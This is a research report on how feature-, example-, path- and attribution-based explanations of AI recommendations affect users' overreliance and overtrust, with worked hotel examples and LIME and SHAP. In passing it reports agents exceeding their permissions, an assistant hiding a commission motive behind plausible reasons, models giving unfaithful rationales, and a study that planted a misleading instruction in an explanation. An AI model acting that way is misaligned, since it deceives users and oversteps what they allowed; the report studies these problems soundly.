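# Explaining AI answers and recommendations to users: four types of explanation and their effect on overreliance and overtrust

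## What overreliance and overtrust are, and how studies measure them

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, and the recommender systems of online shops and streaming services, can show users what an answer or suggestion is based on. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, call this an explanation. It may be a list of the most important factors, a similar past case, a chain of steps or a link to a source. One reason to add explanations is safety, because AI systems make mistakes and users who can see the basis for an output may be better able to catch them. A 2024 paper by Deng and colleagues on proactive conversational agents (assistants that can take the initiative in a conversation) lists four types of explanation: feature-based, example-based, path-based and attribution-based. It also says that user studies validate the idea that explanations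 can reduce overreliance and overtrust.

Overreliance is a behavior and overtrust is a feeling or belief, and researchers measure the two in different ways.

### Right and wrong outputs, accepted and rejected

Most studies start from two facts about each output: whether the AI was right, and whether the user accepted it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, arrange the four combinations in a grid, which in slightly simpler terms looks like this:

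| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. The two rates have different denominators, so a change to the interface can affect one without affecting the other. Someone who accepts every output has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of 0%, however accurate the AI is.

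Studies use the term overreliance differently. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use it to mean accepting a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right. They also show why the share accepted is, alone, a poor guide to accuracy. If an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, a person who accepts seven of its outputs could be 100% accurate, by accepting only the right ones, or 40% accurate, by accepting all three wrong outputs and rejecting three right ones.

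Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the grid itself because it is "outcome-graded", meaning that it judges users by how their decisions turn out. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow this AI when unsure, yet whenever the AI is wrong, the grid classifies the decision as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which reliance is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. This seems the right standard for judging people, but the outcome-graded rate is still useful for judging explanations, because an explanation is supposed to supply information about the case at hand, and the rate measures how many of the AI's mistakes users accepted despite it.

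### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard account of the difference between trust and reliance comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that covers autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their model, a person's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, which they may or may not act on. Workload, self-confidence, time and effort also affect this process.

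A person can trust automation without relying on it. An operator may trust it and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

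Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At the other extreme, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A user may have about the right level of trust in a chat assistant on average but trust it equally on recipes and on drug doses. An explanation that made users uniformly more suspicious would reduce overtrust where the AI is weak but create unwarranted distrust where it is strong.

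Trust also depends on more than accuracy. Lee and See distinguish between a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers intended). A shopping recommender might predict a customer's taste very well and still favour the products with the highest margin. A customer who took it for a neutral adviser would be overtrusting it, even if every suggestion suited them.

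Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, but the scores only partly match behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust and belief scale correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants with higher scores tended to use the AI's explanations more, while those with lower scores tended to use the underlying evidence more. A fall in a trust score is therefore weak evidence of a fall in overreliance, and it is evidence of a fall in overtrust only when the score is compared with how well the system performs.

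### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, participants make a series of decisions with help from an AI, and the researchers know the right answers. Two designs are common. In a decide-first design, participants give their own answer, then see the AI's output and may revise. In a see-at-once design, they see the output from the start. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used a decide-first design and four used a see-at-once design; some used both. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

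The decide-first design makes it possible to see who changed their mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures:

- **Agreement fraction**: final decisions that match the AI's output, divided by all decisions.
- **Switch fraction**: decisions in which the user switched to the AI's answer, divided by all decisions in which the two disagreed at first.
- **Relative AI reliance**: among cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched.
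- **Relative self-reliance**: among cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

The two relative measures leave out cases where the user and the AI began with the same wrong answer. The grid above counts these as overreliance if the user keeps the answer, even though the AI did not cause the mistake. An overreliance rate from a see-at-once study will include an unknown number of such cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by defining reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own.

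Schoeffer and colleagues nonetheless defend the see-at-once design, because many real decisions have no separate stage at which a person decides alone, and because a person's first answer may anchor their second. Their argument applies fairly well to chat assistants, since people often ask a question because they have not yet formed an answer.

Whichever design they choose, researchers need a baseline to compare the explanations with. A no-AI condition shows how well people do alone, but if people with an explained AI do better than that, the AI's answers may account for the whole improvement. A prediction-only condition, which shows people the AI's output without an explanation, isolates the explanation's effect. Fok and Weld list experiments in which a person and an AI with explanations did better together than either alone, but in which the AI's recommendation and a confidence score achieved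 the same result without any explanation.

### Why accuracy can rise while overreliance gets worse

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone. This is the usual argument for keeping a person in the decision, and it is a harder test than doing better than the person alone. Fok and Weld describe a group of studies in which the AI was much better at the task than the people were. Explanations raised people's accuracy in those studies, but never above the AI's own. The explanations may have helped people think, or may simply have persuaded them to defer to the AI.

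For example, suppose two groups each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. One group sees only the AI's answers, and the other also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 64 + 10 = 74% | 76 + 4 = 80% |
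| Underreliance | 16 of 80 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Overreliance | 10 of 20 = 50% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 80% |

Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output produces a right decision. With explanations, accuracy rises by six points, and a researcher who reported only accuracy would call the explanations a success. But users now accept 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes, up from 10. Accuracy still rises because users accept more right outputs too, and right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one. Users with explanations are also no more accurate than the AI alone, since they correct four of its mistakes and reject four of its right answers.

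Signal detection theory can check this reading because it measures how well users tell good outputs from bad separately from how readily they accept outputs in general. On its standard measure of the ability to tell them apart, the group without explanations scored 0.84 and the group with explanations scored 0.80. Users who saw explanations were more willing to accept outputs but no better at judging which ones were good.

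With explanations, users accepted 12 more right outputs, but also 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, users were better off without the explanations. That increase in wrong acceptances is probably tolerable for film suggestions, but it may not be for drug doses.

The group without explanations had an overreliance rate of 50%, which suggests that it relied on the AI far too much, but it would have scored 80% instead of 74% by accepting every output, which suggests that it relied too little. Guo and colleagues raise this problem and address it by splitting the loss in two. R is the best expected score that an ideally rational decision-maker could reach by using the available information to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Rᵐ is the best score for someone who takes the AI's side in disagreements exactly as often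 as the real participants did. If B is the participants' actual score, R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from relying in the wrong cases. Both are divided by the difference between R and the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher, so that results from different experiments can be compared. An explanation can reduce the first loss by changing how often people defer to the AI, but it can reduce the second only by helping them recognize when to defer.

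*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of input, reports a result close to the invented example. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. The gain did not come from catching mistakes, since participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as a sign that explanations helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

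### What is harder to measure with chat assistants

All of these measures assume that an output is either right or wrong and that a user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that both assumptions fail for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. An answer of several paragraphs may contain one false sentence. A user may accept the argument and ignore the recommendation, or the other way round, and it is unclear which of these counts as reliance. Influence also builds up over a conversation, as an early suggestion shapes the user's later questions.

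Researchers can measure overreliance on partly wrong answers by planting the errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a chat assistant built on GPT-4, now an old model. In one task, participants summarized a 700-word article, and the assistant's instructions contained 11 errors. In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the researchers prepared 20 errors, such as false admission prices and wrong locations for attractions. For both tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. In a third task, participants ranked 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert. The assistant's ranking was deliberately wrong, and the researchers compared each person's score with and without the assistant. None of the tasks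 had a condition with a correct assistant, so the experiment could not measure underreliance.

The survival of errors is a sensible but rough measure, because a participant who writes a very short summary will keep few errors even without noticing any. For reasons like this, Liu and colleagues also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, while people with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text.

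*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that researchers can't plant errors in personal and moral questions that have no right answer. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat assistant with a dashboard for industrial tasks, participants had no discrete recommendations to accept or reject, so the researchers asked how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. In Lee and See's terms, this measures intention, the step before behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by results instead, so that a user has overrelied if they used the assistant and did not get the outcome they wanted. For advice, that may only become clear days or weeks later. This definition extends overreliance to open-ended tasks, but it worsens the problem with judging reliance by outcomes, because someone who follows good career advice can still end up in a bad job.

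The definitions are hardest to apply when a user delegates work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on the user's behalf, because the agent may take hundreds of actions that nobody accepts individually. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. They accepted the plan or the test result and left the work itself largely unexamined.

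An agent can also finish the job while acting in ways the user did not want, for instance by exceeding its permissions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, drew up 23 categories of such failures from 163,487 Reddit posts, then showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Their unprompted recollections were a poor guide to how often failures happened, so a questionnaire that only asks people what went wrong is likely to miss many failures.

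## The four types told apart on one recommendation

An agent that finishes the job but oversteps what the user allowed is close to what Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, have in mind when they write about overtrust. They judge proactive assistants on three dimensions. Intelligence is the ability to plan ahead and reach the conversation's goal, adaptivity is the ability to act at a time and pace that suit the user, and civility is respect for the user's boundaries and for general ethical standards. They then define reliance by adaptivity and trust by civility:

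| The agent's behaviour | User accepts it | User rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate** (adaptivity) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Inappropriate** (adaptivity) | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |
| **Respectful** (civility) | Appropriate trust | Undertrust |
| **Disrespectful** (civility) | Overtrust | Appropriate trust |

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant about museum opening hours, and it interrupts with a hotel offer. In this scheme, the user overrelies by going along with the interruption. If the assistant asks for the user's medical history to choose a hotel, the user overtrusts by supplying it.

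Deng and colleagues define both terms differently from most people. They treat overtrust as a failure to act, whereas it usually means an attitude. Their definition of overreliance also differs slightly from the usual one, accepting wrong outputs, because an assistant can give a false answer at just the right moment.

The difference matters for their claim that user studies "validate" the power of explanations to reduce overreliance and overtrust. They cite two studies for overreliance and one for overtrust:

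- **Overreliance:** Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested feature-based and example-based explanations.
- **Overreliance:** Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a path through a maze, either drawn on the maze or spelled out in words. They call these "highlight" and "written" explanations, but both fit the definition of path-based.
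- **Overtrust:** Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, tested coloured keywords, and scores for news articles and their sources. They describe both as feature attribution, which puts the study on the border between feature-based and attribution-based.

In all three studies, the AI made predictions rather than leading a conversation. Mohseni and colleagues measured trust by asking participants how accurate they thought the AI was. Their study therefore can't show whether explanations help people reject disrespectful behaviour. The paper that cites it uses "overtrust" to mean failing to reject such behaviour.

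Deng and colleagues propose the four types but do not test them on users. Their one experiment compares seven chat systems on emotional-support conversations, using automatic scores for qualities such as success, smoothness and toxicity. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational AI* (Deng, 2026), a short overview of the same research programme, does not mention the types.

### One hotel, four explanations

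A traveller asks an assistant for a hotel in Vienna during a conference. The traveller wants to pay at most €150 a night and walk to the conference centre, and mentions that traffic noise was a problem at the last hotel. The assistant recommends the Hotel Corvina. (The hotels and all the figures are invented.)

**Feature-based explanations** show how much each property of the case counted for or against the decision. The traveller might see this:

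| Property of the Hotel Corvina | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Quiet side street | +30 |
| Ten-minute walk to the conference centre | +25 |
| €140 a night | +10 |
| No breakfast | −15 |

The effects are relative to an average hotel in Vienna, so the Corvina scored 50 points above average. A traveller who never eats breakfast can see that the assistant lowered the hotel's score for something that doesn't matter to them.

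**Example-based explanations** show similar or typical cases together with what the AI decided on them:

> Hotel Brenner, which is on a quiet side street, a 12-minute walk away, and costs €145, was recommended to a traveller with a similar request. Hotel Sonnfeld, which is on a tram route, an 8-minute walk away, and costs €125, was not recommended to that traveller.

Chen and colleagues define this type in almost the same way, but note that such explanations often include the true outcome. In this example, the outcome might be a noise complaint from the guest who stayed at the Brenner. Without the outcomes, the traveller can see whether the assistant is consistent but not whether it has been right.

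**Path-based explanations** show the steps that led from the starting point to the decision:

> 212 hotels in Vienna → 64 at €150 or less → 17 within a 15-minute walk → 5 on quiet streets → Hotel Corvina, the one with the best guest rating

The traveller can see where hotels dropped out, and may be happy to walk for 20 minutes if that opens up more choices.

**Attribution-based explanations** tie the output to specific parts of the input or to outside sources:

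> You mentioned that traffic noise was a problem at your last hotel. A guest who stayed at the Corvina in February wrote: "Our room faced the courtyard and we heard nothing all night."

The traveller's message is part of the input, and the review is an outside source. A link to the review would also let the traveller check whether the guest complained about anything else.

Deng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends the K-pop group Blackpink to a tired user who wants refreshing music. Their feature-based explanation is that the group is similar to the user's favourite singers. Their path explanation goes from music to K-pop to Blackpink, and their attribution-based explanation cites the words "so tired" and "refreshing music" in the user's message. Their example-based explanation is a comment from another listener who felt energetic after hearing one of the group's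 songs. But the comment doesn't include a decision by the assistant on a similar case, so by their definitions it looks more like an outside source, which would make it attribution-based.

Any of the four types can appear as a chart, a list or ordinary prose. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, present a patient's risk of returning to hospital both as a chart of weighted factors and as a conversation. They also show how a bar labelled "prior admissions = +0.78" could be replaced by a statement that past hospital visits were the strongest factor. That statement is still a feature-based explanation, though it omits the exact weight. A chat assistant's written explanation can be any of the four types, or mix several in one paragraph.

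### Where feature-based ends and attribution-based begins

Feature-based and attribution-based explanations often come from the same calculation. Many methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The simplest way is to remove the part and measure how much the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, and takes the scores from the formula's coefficients. Shapley methods average the effect of adding a part to many combinations of the other parts. In each method, a part can be a property in a table, such as price, or a word in a sentence.

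Chen and colleagues used LIME for both kinds of input. In one task, the AI predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and participants saw a bar chart of properties such as age and occupation. In the other, the AI predicted a person's profession from an online biography, and participants saw the biography with its most influential words in red if they supported the prediction and in blue if they supported a different profession. Chen and colleagues call both displays feature-based. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly uses "highlight explanations" and "input feature explanations" as synonyms.

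Mohseni and colleagues' labels are almost the reverse. Their "XAI-attention" assistant coloured the keywords in headlines and articles. Their "XAI-attribution" assistant showed a chart of how much the headline, the article text and the source each counted, plus a score for each article and its three most important sentences. The chart shows the weight of named properties, as a feature-based explanation does, while the coloured keywords mark specific parts of the text.

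It makes sense to call an explanation feature-based when it weighs named properties, and attribution-based when it points to a passage, a message or a source, because users can do different things with each. A traveller who sees a weight for "quiet side street" can ask whether quietness should count for that much. If the explanation quotes a review, the traveller can read the review and judge whether it supports the recommendation. Highlighted words are attribution-based under this rule. This report keeps a study's own label where it differs, so Chen and colleagues' coloured words remain feature-based. Some displays are both, such as a table that gives "quiet side street" 30 points and quotes the message in which the traveller complained about noise.

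### Confidence scores, sales reasons and reasoning traces

An assistant could also tell the traveller that it is 87% confident in its recommendation. Deng and colleagues treat confidence as part of reliability, separate from explanations. This seems right, because the number indicates how likely the recommendation is to be good but gives no reason for it. Mohseni and colleagues also separate the two, since participants in their condition without explanations still saw the AI's confidence. Their study therefore compares explanations with a prediction plus a confidence score, which is a stricter test than comparing them with a prediction alone if the score itself helps people spot mistakes.

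A reason for the confidence score, however, can be an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a method that explains a model's uncertainty about a factual claim by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. For the Corvina, the assistant might give an attribution-based explanation, saying that it is only 60% confident because one guest called the rooms quiet and another complained about building work next door.

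Sales reasons are harder to classify. "Only two rooms left" is a reason to book quickly, but it doesn't explain why the assistant chose this hotel over others, so it belongs to none of the four types. "This is our most popular hotel" is a feature-based explanation if the assistant offers popularity as the reason for its choice. If popularity played no part in the ranking, the explanation is false but still feature-based.

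The reason the seller leaves out may matter more. Deng and colleagues discuss assistants that steer a conversation towards a product, and warn that users may lose trust if the seller alone chooses the product. Suppose the assistant favours the Corvina because the hotel pays a high commission. An honest version of the table above would have a row for the commission, probably at the top. Without that row, the table would mislead the traveller even if every other row were correct.

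A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, looks most like a path-based explanation. If the trace goes through price, distance and noise and ends at the Corvina, and the traveller can read it, it has the form of a path. The model produces the trace *r* from the input *x*, then produces the answer *y* from both *x* and *r*, so the trace can affect the answer. An explanation written afterwards depends on *x* and *y* and comes too late to affect *y*. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a coherent trace may only rationalise an answer that other factors produced, so calling a trace path-based describes its form and doesn't establish that the model followed the path.

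### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this problem are faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some researchers instead use "faithfulness" to mean that an output agrees with the user's input. An assistant that recommends a €190 hotel to someone with a €150 limit is unfaithful in this sense, even if it explains its choice accurately.

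An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. To illustrate the first case, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and generates an explanation citing the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin levels as the basis for the prediction. A physician finds this sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the day of the week of the appointment.

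Their opposite case is a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A model may have memorised the answer. An explanation that described the memorisation would be faithful but wouldn't teach the student anything. The student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, whether or not the model calculated it that way.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use, with doctors needing faithfulness and students needing plausibility. They group conversational agents with educational tools as applications that benefit from plausibility. That grouping is hard to accept for an assistant that gives medical advice or earns a commission. In the epilepsy case, a faithful explanation would have mentioned the day of the week, and the physician would have found it absurd and probably rejected the prediction.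 An implausible explanation can help a user catch a mistake, provided it is faithful.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that language models produce plausible explanations by default. The models learn from human-written text, and developers then train them further on human ratings. Raters tend to prefer answers that seem coherent. Neither step directly rewards an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

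In the hotel example, the table and the path both look plausible, but they describe different procedures. A very quiet hotel at €155 could win if the assistant adds up points, but not if it first removes every hotel above €150. Unless the assistant combines the two procedures, at least one of the explanations is unfaithful, and the traveller can't tell which from how plausible they look.

An explanation that quotes the user's own words may still not show what produced the recommendation. In one of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a man planning a weekend trip asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those preferences shaped the recommendation or the assistant put the reason together afterwards. Mathur and Desai worry that such a fluent, personal answer may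 encourage overtrust.

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly either, so they usually test faithfulness by changing something and measuring the effect:

- **Highlighted words:** They delete the highlighted words, which should make the model less confident in its prediction. They also delete everything else, which should leave the prediction unchanged.
- **Written explanations:** They insert a word into the input. If the new word changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.
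- **Reasoning traces:** They cut the trace short or add mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the trace probably had little influence on it.

A change that should not affect the answer can be just as revealing. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model judged whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. It answered yes and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two answer options were reversed, it answered no and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. The order of the options changed the answer, and the model produced a football reason to fit each one.

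None of these tests settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training a model to do better on one test of its reasoning traces does not consistently improve its results on others, which suggests the tests measure different things. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to name the test they used.

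*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across the models it tested, with larger models generally producing better explanations. However, the sample was small, and GPT-4o, a language model that is now old, judged plausibility instead of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that, among explanations that highlight text, those that best matched the passages people had marked as important did worse on one measure of faithfulness. Because the evidence is mixed, users shouldn't take an explanation's plausibility as a sign that it is faithful.

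Sometimes, though, users can check an output without knowing how the AI reached it. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated their AI, so its explanations had no reasoning to be faithful to, but participants could still follow the path and see whether it went through a wall. The traveller can also read the guest review and decide whether it supports the recommendation, even if the assistant only found it afterwards. But with the feature-based table, the traveller can find out whether the street is quiet and still has to take the assistant's word that quietness was worth 30 points.

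## Feature-based explanations: showing what counted for and against

When an assistant credits a hotel with 30 points for its quiet street, that number has to come from a calculation. If the assistant adds up weighted properties, its developers can read the weights directly from the model. Neural networks and other complex models don't have one weight per property, so developers estimate each property's influence from outside the model, with methods such as LIME and SHAP.

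### How LIME and SHAP compute the weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For a program that sorts texts into categories, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the program on every copy and record its output.
3. Weight each copy by how similar it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with one coefficient per word, using only a handful of words, so that it matches the program's outputs as closely as possible on the most similar copies.

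The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimizes

> Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where *f* is the program, *z* is a changed copy, z′ records which words remain in it, and π(z) is its similarity to the original. The formula only has to hold near the case in question, so a word can count heavily in one review and hardly at all in another.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. If the program's output changes very irregularly even among similar inputs, no linear formula will describe it well. LIME also can't find a cause that is unaffected by removing parts of the input. For photos, it greys out patches, which would never reveal that a program labels photos "retro" because of their overall sepia tone.

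*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its output without any information about that case. What a feature adds depends on which features the model already has, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

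Suppose an assistant estimates the probability that a traveller will like a hotel, using only the hotel's price and whether the street is quiet. Its estimate is 0.2 with neither piece of information, 0.5 with only the price, 0.4 with only the fact that the street is quiet, and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Price adds | Quiet street adds |
|---|---|---|
| Price first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
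| Quiet street first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The two values sum to 0.7, which is exactly the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. For any number of features, the value of feature *i* is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where *F* is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and f(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in *S*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, that share is always one half.

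Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this one meets three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With its usual settings, LIME can violate the first condition. In the hotel example, a linear fit that weights all four combinations equally also gives 0.4 and 0.3, but the hotel's total comes to 0.85 instead of 0.9.

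Developers usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of feature combinations, because twenty features have more than a million. They also have to decide what to use in place of a feature, such as price, when SHAP leaves it out. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, set out the main options, which include filling in a fixed value such as the average, drawing prices at random from the data, and drawing them only from cases similar to the one being explained. These choices can produce different weights, so two SHAP charts of the same decision may differ without either containing an error.

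### How the weights reach the user

The most common display is a bar chart, with bars in one direction for features that counted in favour and in the other for features that counted against. For text, the interface can colour the influential words, and for images it can lay a heatmap over the areas that mattered most. Both are close to attribution-based explanations. The interface can also list pros and cons without numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, with sneezing and headache listed as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. A chat assistant could put the pros and cons in a sentence: "I chose the Corvina mainly because the street is quiet and it's close to the conference centre, though it doesn't serve breakfast."

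Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law, found the SHAP plots confusing, and one said they usually understand written text better than plots. Most of the heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) agreed that SHAP gives an excellent quick overview, but they wanted a second kind of explanation for predictions that seemed uncertain. These preferences are a poor guide to whether explanations help people make better decisions.

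Many users barely look at feature-based explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. The AI was wrong in 4 of the 15 cases. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the others also saw feature weights as coloured table cells, a bar chart or a text. Compared with the prediction-only group, participants took about 1.9 times as long over their final choice with coloured cells, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4.0 times with the text. Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the final choice in 44.8% of cases.

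Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. That figure probably overstates their carelessness, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI had just agreed with their own correct answer. People generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. This saves effort, but it also makes users less likely to read an explanation carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

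Outside experiments, interest in feature-based explanations is also mixed. In a hospital deployment described in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the SHAP explanations of their schedules. Nurses who viewed them more were more satisfied (r = .456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the charts.

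### Whether users catch more mistakes

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of coloured words. It used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people couldn't do much better just by deferring to the AI. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from RoBERTa, a language model that is now very old. RoBERTa was wrong on 8 of the 50. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and confidence score from the start, and some groups also saw the words that LIME identified as most influential. Each condition had about 100 people.

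On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance because it beats both people and the AI alone. Those who also saw coloured words reached 88%. The coloured words made people more accurate when the AI was right, but also increased overreliance and so made them less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

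Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with explanations written by people instead of feature-based ones. The study used 20 questions from the US law school admission test, of which the AI got 7 wrong. No automatic method could produce sensible explanations, so the researchers condensed the reasons in a test-preparation book and wrote supporting arguments in the same style for the wrong answers.

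The book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the cases that the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and since participants learned the right answer after every review, they may have noticed obvious mistakes and started to rely on the AI less. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes.

Another version of the interface also coloured the strongest words for the other answer when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. People agreed with the AI less often on those uncertain cases, but their final accuracy didn't rise significantly. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right. Few participants seem to have used the colours to check the AI's reasoning. Of 409 people whose descriptions of their approach the researchers analysed, 17 said they used the explanation this way, and 29 said it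 helped them read faster.

LIME only approximates a model, and the approximation might explain results obtained with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by showing people the model itself. In four preregistered experiments, about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, mostly at New York levels, with help from a linear formula. Everyone shown the model's prediction for an apartment saw the same prediction, but some also saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

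The formula accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. It had no single error rate because its outputs were prices. To test whether people could catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high.

- **Experiments 1 and 2:** People who saw the weights corrected the mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The result held when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.
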